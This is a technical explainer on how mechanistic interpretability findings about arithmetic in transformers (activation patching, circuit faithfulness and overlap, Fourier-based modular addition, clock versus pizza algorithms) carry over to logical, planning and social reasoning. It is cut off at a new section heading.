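# How well interpretability results on arithmetic carry over to other kinds of reasoning

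## What a mechanism in a network is, and three ways a finding can carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its answers. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network while it runs, and alter them to see what changes. They have to work out the network's inner steps because those steps emerge in training and nobody designs them. Researchers often study arithmetic, since a sum has one right answer and a computer can generate thousands of sums. There are now fairly detailed accounts of how some language models add two numbers, but it is much less clear how far those accounts help explain other things the same models do, such as drawing a conclusion from premises, planning a few steps ahead or keeping track of what somebody believes.

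In interpretability research, a mechanism is the series of steps inside a network that turns an input into an answer. A single short prompt can show what each kind of reasoning involves.

| Kind | Example prompt | Answer | One changed detail | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 132 - 129 = | 3 | 132 becomes 130 | 1 |
| Logical | All violins are instruments. Some antiques are not instruments. Does it follow that some antiques are not violins? | Yes | "All violins" becomes "Some violins" | No |
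| Planning | The chest in the attic is locked. Its key is in the kitchen. To look inside the chest, which room do you visit first? | Kitchen | "locked" becomes "open" | Attic |
| Social | Anna puts her keys in the drawer and leaves. Ben moves them to the shelf. Where will Anna look first? | Drawer | "leaves" becomes "watches" | Shelf |

Arithmetic here means calculation with explicit numbers. Logical reasoning means deciding what follows from stated premises, whatever their subject. In planning, a later goal determines an earlier step. In social reasoning, the answer depends on what another person believes, wants or feels, which may not match the facts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead groups arithmetic, logic and the reading of computer code as "formal reasoning", because a single network in the human brain supports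 all three.

Each row of the table holds a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in a single detail that changes the right answer. Most of the methods below depend on such pairs.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is why mechanistic research focuses mainly on them. A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama 3 keeps any number of up to three digits whole, while Google's Gemma 2 splits it into single digits. Because of this difference, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) ran the arithmetic task in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* on Llama 3 alone. The model uses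 the tokens it receives to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One such run is called a forward pass. A longer answer takes many forward passes, each with the newest token added to the input.

At every token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and then passes through the model's layers, each of which adds to it twice. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, with some normalising steps left out, as

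$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. The final stream is therefore a running total, to which every component has contributed a separate amount. That makes it possible to change one contribution, let the later layers respond, and see what happens to the answer.

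Attention heads move information from one position to another. In "132 - 129 =", the model must produce its answer at the equals sign, where the stream initially contains nothing about either number, so heads must bring that information over. An MLP works within a single position. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to that number. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP combines them into a representation of the bridge. The values that heads and neurons output on a given input are their activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as "ends in 6".

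### Finding the circuit for a subtraction

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task. To look for one, a researcher could start with two prompts from Han and colleagues' set of subtraction problems, 132 - 129 and 130 - 129, whose answers are 3 and 1. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves every activation. The researcher also measures how strongly the model favours 3 over 1, usually by subtracting the logit for 1 from the logit for 3. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For illustration, the difference might be +6 on the first prompt and −4 on the second.

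The researcher then uses activation patching, running the model on 130 - 129 again but replacing one component's activation with the value saved from 132 - 129. If the score rises from −4 towards +6, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two problems. The researcher repeats this for every component and keeps the ones that change the score.

The copying can also go the other way, from the 130 run into the 132 run, to see which replacement spoils a correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. Suppose one head delivers the last digit of the first number, another delivers its rough size, and a later neuron needs both. Pasting one good value into the 130 run restores nothing, because the other head still carries the wrong value, but pasting one bad value into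 the 132 run breaks the answer. If either head were enough on its own, one good value would restore the answer and one bad value would not break it. Restoring the answer shows that a component is sufficient, while breaking the answer shows that it is necessary.

Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts here contain a minus sign, so a component that registers "subtract" has nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it changes almost nothing. Finding that component would require a different second prompt, such as 132 + 129. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with prompts about political leaders. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden finds the components that process who the person is, but misses any that register that the answer should be a country. Every circuit found this way depends on the chosen pair of prompts, so part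 of the difference between a subtraction circuit and a circuit for syllogisms may come from the choice of pairs.

The candidate circuit then has to pass a test by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what breaks. Setting activations to zero is the crudest way. Real activations are seldom zero, though, so the model may fail simply because it is in a state it never normally enters. Hanna and colleagues therefore leave the circuit working on the original prompt and give everything outside it the values from the altered one. They measure faithfulness as

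$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score when everything runs on the altered prompt, and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit escapes the replacement. With the invented numbers above, a circuit that reaches +4.5 has a faithfulness of (4.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.85, which is the level at which Hanna and colleagues accept a circuit. A value above 1 suggests that the circuit leaves out components that were pushing against the right answer.

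Two complications recur when researchers test a network by disabling some components or keeping only some. Some models have backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables another head and then take over much of its work, so the disabled head looks less important than it is. The result also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components with keeping only those its search had selected. Keeping them all raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

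Patching every component separately is slow. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 and tiny by present standards, already has 32,491 connections to try. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. For neuron $i$ it takes

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

that is, the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the rate at which the score $M$ changes when that activation changes slightly. If a neuron stands at 2.0 on 132 - 129 and at 0.5 on 130 - 129, and the rate is 0.4, the estimate is that patching it would shift the score by 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that yields all the rates together, cover the whole network.

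The estimate assumes that the score responds linearly, which is often untrue. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error varied from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, the estimate ranked the head with the seventh-largest real effect twenty-seventh. Attribution patching is good enough to shortlist components, but a claim about a mechanism should also rest on a direct intervention. Han and colleagues use it to select neurons and then run ablations.

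### Measuring how alike two circuits are

Once there are circuits $A$ and $B$ for two tasks, the simplest comparison is to count what they have in common. Circuit overlap is their intersection divided by their union:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Cross-task faithfulness is the faithfulness formula again, with the circuit from one task and the prompts from the other:

$$F(A \to B) = \frac{m_B(A) - m_B(\emptyset)}{m_B - m_B(\emptyset)}$$

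Here $m_B(A)$ is the score on task $B$ when only circuit $A$ escapes the replacement.

Two circuits can overlap heavily and still have low cross-task faithfulness. Suppose a subtraction circuit and a syllogism circuit have 100 neurons each and share 80, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. The 20 neurons found only in the syllogism circuit might be the ones that turn the verdict into "Yes" or "No". If the whole model scores +5 on syllogisms, −5 when fully corrupted, and −4 with only the subtraction circuit in place, that circuit recovers 1 of the 10 points lost, and cross-task faithfulness is 0.1. Conversely, if a subtraction circuit of 20 neurons lies wholly inside a syllogism circuit of 200, the overlap is only 0.1, but the larger circuit may do subtraction almost perfectly.

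Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a real case of this in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a country's capital and the circuit for naming a thing's category (e.g. diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58, counted in heads and MLPs. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains the difference.

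Because overlap counts vital and marginal components equally, the same three researchers came to regard cross-task faithfulness as an important measure of likeness too. But that measure can overstate likeness, since a big enough circuit will perform tolerably on tasks it has little to do with. Overlap figures also need two baselines, the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between circuits for the same task. If each circuit is a random 0.1% of a model's neurons, the expected overlap is about 0.05%, so even a few per cent is far above chance. Two circuits for the same task may overlap less than one would think. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest.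 A low overlap between arithmetic and another task is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms until one knows how much arithmetic circuits overlap with each other.

### Three senses of "carrying over"

A finding about arithmetic can carry over to another kind of reasoning in three ways. The first is component reuse, where the model uses the same attention heads or neurons for both tasks. The second is a shared algorithm, where the model carries out the same kind of procedure in both, perhaps with different components. The third is transfer of method, where a technique or lesson developed on one task works on the other.

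The first two often go together. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium works out which of two people receives a gift with how it names the colour of one object among several. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, and in both, some heads detected a repeated word and others used that signal to choose what to copy. The procedures were similar but not identical, because the signal marked a name to avoid in the gift task and pointed to the object in question in the colour task.

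However, two tasks can share components without sharing a procedure. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads", most of them in the first two layers, that many unrelated tasks depend on. When researchers disable them, the model tends to repeat itself or produce gibberish. Such a head would appear in both a subtraction circuit and a circuit for Anna's keys, increasing their overlap. But knowing about it would not help explain how the model works out where Anna will look, and neither would a tool built to read digits from activations.

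The same algorithm can also run on different components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces one algorithm, for learning from examples in the prompt, through three models. In Qwen, two identifiable heads perform a certain step, while in Llama and SmolLM3 many heads share it. Separate models have no components in common, so only the algorithm could have carried over. The method for finding it may not carry over, because a search that tests heads one at a time suits Qwen's two heads but could easily miss a step that many weak heads perform together. Two tasks inside one model could also share an algorithm but use different components. Neither overlap nor cross-task faithfulness would detect this, since both depend on the same components being used in both tasks.

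Detecting a shared algorithm takes a different kind of comparison. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used a small task, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Their test measures how well a linear transformation converts one network's internal representations into another's, and compares that with the fit between a network and altered versions of itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The four sorting solutions are therefore partly alike. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how finely one describes the steps, and the same is true of any claim that a model deduces "in the same way"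 as it adds.

Transfer of method requires the least similarity between mechanisms. Heimersheim and Nanda teach activation patching with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and the same procedure works on 132 - 129, even though recalling a building's location and subtracting need not share any heads or steps. Warnings also carry over. Researchers first found backup heads in the gift task, so anyone who ablates a head in a subtraction circuit and sees little change now has reason to check for a backup head.

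## Why so many mechanistic studies use arithmetic

Each step in finding a circuit, from pairing two prompts to scoring the answer, is easier with arithmetic than with stories or plans, and researchers usually give this as their reason for choosing it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a task "straightforward to evaluate and interpret". Some researchers also treat arithmetic as representative of reasoning in general. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models solve reasoning tasks with general algorithms or from memory, and used arithmetic "as a representative task". Calling arithmetic representative is a much stronger claim than calling it convenient, and the two claims are in tension because the features that make arithmetic convenient are mostly ones that other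 reasoning lacks.

### A single right answer

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) notes that "success at arithmetic is easy to measure", since a computer can mark the answers. If the numbers are small enough, researchers can even check every possible question. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 after 112. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, so they trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran three language models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

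Scoring is harder when several answers are acceptable. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 short, unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number from 33 to 99 completes correctly. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. But a model that always answered 99 would get the highest possible score, so they added a second score, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it.

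World knowledge still affected the results. The model's probabilities for end years dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few wars or pilgrimages in its training text last longer. An end year of 99 is as correct arithmetically as 33, but less plausible for a war. This task mainly required comparing two numbers, whereas predicting how a friend will take bad news depends mostly on world knowledge, and nobody could list the acceptable answers.

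### Pairs of prompts on demand

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) use the unlimited supply of question pairs that arithmetic provides. They filled templates such as "How much is … plus …?" with random numbers, and patched activations between two questions that differed only in those numbers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attention in the middle layers and MLPs around layer 20 both had large effects on the model's answer at the end of the prompt. Either group of components could have been carrying the two numbers in the question or the result.

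To tell components that carry the operands from those that carry the result, the researchers drew new pairs with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component should then disturb the model if it carries operands, but not if it carries the result. Patching the late MLPs lost most of its effect, while patching attention had much the same effect as before, so the result appears to come from the MLPs. In a third set of pairs, the researchers kept the numbers and changed the operation, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product.

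It is hard to build the same controls for a story in which Ben moves Anna's keys from the drawer to the shelf after she leaves. Replacing "drawer" with "basket" gives a pair as clean as 132 and 130, but patching between the two versions finds only components that carry the container's name. Replacing "leaves" with "watches" changes Anna's belief, but it also makes that belief match the facts, so a model can now answer correctly by giving the keys' current location without tracking what Anna believes. Patching between these two stories would find components that track her belief, but also any that only choose between the first and last places mentioned.

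25 + 7 and 14 + 18 have the same answer, and the equivalent in a story would be different events that leave Anna with the same belief. For example, she might stay in the room but look out of the window while Ben moves the keys. That adds words, which shifts every later token to a new position, and leaves it unclear whether she heard him. A reader could also object that Anna will try the shelf first if Ben is always tidying up.

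The planning question, about a locked chest in the attic whose key is in the kitchen, has a similar problem. Moving the key to the cellar changes the answer but not the plan. Changing "locked" to "open" changes the plan, but it also shortens it from two steps to one and makes the sentence about the key irrelevant. A model could also get both versions right without planning, by naming the key's location whenever the word "locked" appears.

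### Difficulty and procedure are known in advance

Experimenters can control how difficult a sum is. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) split 2,000 problems evenly by number of terms (two or three), operand length (two or three digits) and whether they required a carry.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, also knew beforehand which sums would be hardest. In 555 + 448, the carry from the last column passes through all the others, so the first digit of 1003 depends on the last digits of both numbers. An earlier one-layer model had solved 045 + 046 but answered 0901 instead of 1001 to 555 + 446. Quirke, Neo and Barez added many sums with these long chains of carries to the training data, and 29 of their 46 small models then made fewer than ten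 mistakes in a million questions. By contrast, the number of characters in a story or steps in a plan is a poor guide to difficulty, since even a story about two people can depend on an unspoken motive.

Researchers also know at least one correct way to add. For most tasks they don't, and as Quirke and colleagues point out, a proposed circuit may then be genuine or "merely a plausible-looking artifact". Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, started from the school method of adding the digits in each column and carrying the one, and looked for the parts of the network that do each job. Quirke and colleagues write such jobs as formulas. If $D_n$ and $D'_n$ are the two digits in column $n$, one job is to compute $(D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10$. Another is to classify the column as producing a carry if the digits add up to 10 or more, producing none if they add up to 8 or less,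 and undecided if they add up to 9, because it then produces a carry only if the column to its right does. A researcher can work out these values for any sum, disable a component of the network and check whether the expected digits go wrong.

A hypothesis this exact can also fail. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to give one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ is the position of the digit:

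$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests that the network computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Simple linear readouts seemed to confirm this, because they recovered the results of the first three steps almost perfectly from the activations at the position of $D$.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that position with values from another prompt. If the output were reading $N/B^D$ there, values from a prompt with a different $N$ should have changed the answer, but they never did. Values from a prompt with a different $D$ switched the answer to that of the other prompt 99.84% of the time. The output was therefore reading only $D$ from that position, even though the quotient was also available there. They write that in language and vision,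 the relevant relations are "rarely specified precisely enough to define a candidate internal algorithm". Logic is a partial exception, since it has formal proof procedures, but there is no agreed procedure to test for working out what Anna thinks. Even when a correct procedure is known, a network may have learned a different one that works just as well.

### Answers of one token, from models small enough to dissect

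If the answer is a single token, the model does the whole calculation in one forward pass, and researchers can measure success from one logit at one position. Kantamneni and Tegmark "focus on the single-token regime for simplicity". The range of single-token numbers depends on the tokenizer and runs up to 361 for GPT-J, 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) leaves Qwen2.5 out of its arithmetic experiments because that model splits most two- and three-digit numbers, which might mix the circuit for the sum with whatever the model uses to write several tokens in a row. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, restricts subtraction to positive results to keep answers to one token where possible.

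Restricting studies to short answers also excludes some arithmetic. A model that writes 1003 digit by digit has to work out all the carries before it writes the 1, and it can use the earlier digits when it writes the later ones. Proofs and plans depend far more on what the model has already written. A planning question can have a one-word answer such as "kitchen" only when it is about the first room rather than the whole plan.

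Small models can do arithmetic, and they are easier to analyze than large ones. Most of the models that Quirke and colleagues trained had about 10 million parameters and took under an hour to train on a single GPU. Their vocabulary held only digits and operators, so they couldn't be tested on questions written in words. Researchers who use pretrained models may also choose one that is easier to study over one that is better at the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of their sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%, but they concentrated on GPT-J, the less accurate model, because its simpler MLPs make single neurons easier to interpret.

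### Which problems get into the data

These conveniences partly act as filters, as do the habits of keeping only problems that a model solves and dropping pairs that don't line up token by token. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, for example, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for circuits in three Llama models chosen for their tokenizer, using only correctly answered prompts.

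| Study | Numbers used | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanna and colleagues, on year spans | Years in the 1100s to 1700s | Years that GPT-2 keeps as one token, such as 1700 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Prompts the model gets wrong |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Operands up to 99 | Prompts the model gets wrong, in patching experiments |
| Naganna and colleagues | Up to 999 | Prompts the model gets wrong, in the search for circuits |
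| de Varda and colleagues | Operands of two or three digits | Pairs of unequal token length, and pairs to which the model gives the same answer |

Nikankin and colleagues kept only correct answers so that the circuit would contain only components responsible for them. That is sensible, but the resulting account may not explain the model's mistakes. De Varda and colleagues avoided this limitation by looking for the components behind whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong.

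Keeping only a model's correct answers leaves almost no lucky guesses when an arithmetic problem has a thousand possible answers. The same filter would work less well on stories. If a story has two possible hiding places, a model that guesses is right half the time, so many lucky guesses would remain.

Keeping only the problems a model gets right also limits researchers to what the models of the time can solve. GPT-J got fewer than 10% of three-operand questions right, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned another model, which still reached only about 40%. Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, another older model, got at most 12% on any of their three-operand sets. These low scores help explain why the detailed accounts are mostly about problems with two numbers. Newer models have much less difficulty. The 13 that de Varda and colleagues tested had a median accuracy of 87.4% on sums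 written in digits, half of which had three terms.

### How the choice reinforced itself

Mechanistic studies of arithmetic grew out of research on how networks learn. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) recommended small generated datasets as "fertile ground" for studying how networks come to generalise beyond their training examples. Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition because small transformers learn it in a puzzling way, generalising long after they have fit the training data. They worked out the mechanism, but warned that their measures of progress were specific to small networks and one task. In May 2023, a study by Stolfo and colleagues and the GPT-2 year-span study applied the same kind of analysis to pretrained language models.

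Later researchers then inherited tools as well as a topic. Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of a patch with a formula that Nikankin and colleagues took over in 2024 and Naganna and colleagues in 2026. It simplifies to

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the prompt, $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that supplies the patch, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after patching. If a patch raises the probability of $r'$ from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of $r$ from 0.8 to 0.4, both ratios are 2 and the effect is (2 + 2)/2 − 1 = 1. The formula assumes that each prompt has one right answer, with a probability that can be read off directly. Sums fit this assumption, but anyone who wants to use the formula on planning must first find planning problems that fit it too.

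Arithmetic studies also share prompts, models and candidate algorithms. *MIB* adapts its prompts from Stolfo and colleagues. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, and took their candidate algorithm from Nanda and colleagues. Researchers first chose arithmetic because it was convenient, but the literature they produced has become another reason to choose it. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues wrote in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that modular addition is "very well studied" and has therefore become "a standard testbed". De Varda and colleagues chose arithmetic in 2026 as "a domain whose internals are well characterized in LLMs".

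One good reason to study arithmetic is that it is already well characterized, so researchers can check each other's work. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded networks from a 2023 study that had reported two different algorithms for modular addition, and argued that both kinds of network use the same one. Few other kinds of reasoning have had enough attention for such a dispute. But the well-characterized cases are mostly short sums in a handful of models, and researchers disagree about whether studying more of them is the best use of their time.

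### A contrast borrowed from neuroscience

Another reason to study arithmetic is that it is "a typical testbed in human studies" of how language relates to other thought, according to *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026). The paper cites a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues in which patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of grammar, could still do calculations with nested structure. Brain imaging also suggests that people process nested arithmetic expressions mainly in regions outside the language network. The separation may not be complete, since Nakai and Okanoya reported in 2018 that the structure of an expression in either language or arithmetic can affect how people process a similar structure in the other.

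Arithmetic makes a useful contrast with language because the two are similar in form. The brackets in 2 + (3 * 1) group its parts much as phrases group the words in a sentence. Kisako and colleagues could also write the same calculation in digits or in words, and could ask a model to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" without solving it. Comparing these versions separates the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the calculation. That would be difficult with a question about Anna, because the problem exists only in words.

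This design tests whether calculation is separate from grammar. Even a clear separation would not show whether calculation shares anything with deduction or planning. Brain research suggests it may share something with deduction, since the network that Han and colleagues describe supports arithmetic, logic and code. If language models were organised similarly, findings about arithmetic should carry over to syllogisms better than to Anna's keys.

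## Small networks trained on a single task

The most complete accounts of how networks do arithmetic describe small transformers trained on a single operation. The best-known example is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. It has one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it adds numbers by converting them to angles.

### Adding on a circle

People do much the same when they read a clock. Each hour stands for 30°, and a four-hour shift that starts at 9 ends at 1 because 270° and 120° make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. To add modulo $n$, the network represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/n$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $n$. A feature that represents a number by its angle on a circle is called a Fourier feature. Ordinary trigonometry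 then gives the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products between them. For each possible answer $c$, the network then works out

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. This step is easy, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the network can store in its output weights. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over a few frequencies.

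Take 8 + 6 modulo 12, with $k = 1$. The number 8 sits at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 sits at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 30° away and score 0.87, so the right answer wins by about 0.13. Adding a second frequency, $k = 5$, gives these scores:

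| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At frequency 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so 1 and 3 land far from 2. The closest numbers to 2 are instead 7 and 9, which score low at frequency 1. The top score has only doubled, but the margin has grown from 0.13 to 1.

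The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits significantly raised the network's loss, a measure of its error. Keeping only these five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was not helping the network to add.

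They could also watch the mechanism form. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric circuit, while its performance on unseen sums barely changed. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only afterwards, as it discarded the memorised answers, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Someone tracking only accuracy would have dated the mechanism thousands of passes too late.

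The same solution can appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures and also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with attention that gave every position the same fixed weight. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, and many networks of each kind arranged the numbers on circles. The researchers found the procedure described above, which they called the clock, in networks with normal attention. Fixed attention can only add the two numbers' features, not multiply them, and the networks that had it seemed to use another procedure, which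 the researchers called the pizza.

The pizza procedure starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, 0.87 of the way to the rim. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, it lies on the rim at 1 o'clock. The directions 1 and 7 are two ends of one line through the centre, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 fall on that line. Every other answer has a line of its own. The network therefore has to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in, and it can do this with absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. The score becomes

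$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness. In 10 + 4 the two numbers are directly opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, as 59 is, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one can be near each other on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

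Zhong and colleagues used the same factor to tell the procedures apart, because it makes the right answer's score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. When they isolated single circles in a fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula for about 75%. They then mixed normal and fixed attention in different proportions. Networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of normal attention rose, and wider networks did so at a higher share.

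According to the universality hypothesis, different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains that if the hypothesis is true, insights from small models will transfer to the large ones people use, and that if it is false, researchers should concentrate on automated tools that work on large models directly. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition looked like a counterexample in about the simplest task available. If a change to attention is enough to alter how a network adds, researchers can hardly assume that a language model performs deduction the way it performs addition.

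Three later papers argue that the counterexample fails. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both procedures to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 leave remainder 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both sets. The networks use looser sets, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. In the table above, frequency 1 favours 1, 2 and 3, frequency 5 favours 2, 7 and 9, and only 2 is in both sets. On their account, clock and pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm.

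Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They could not explain why a one-layer network without trainable embeddings learns about $n/2$ frequencies, or why adding embeddings or a second layer cuts this to a few.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further and argued that the pure clock does not arise naturally at all. They studied hundreds of networks, looking at groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency. The combined activity of these groups formed the same flat disc in clock networks as in pizza networks. In clock networks it was also strongest when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and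 colleagues, argues that both designs have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products later in the network.

The case that clocks and pizzas belong to one family is strong for the first layer. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the outputs, so part of the disagreement is about how much two procedures must differ to count as two algorithms, as it was with the sorting networks. Some networks also fit neither description. By a strict test, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones arranged numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

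### From sums to shuffles

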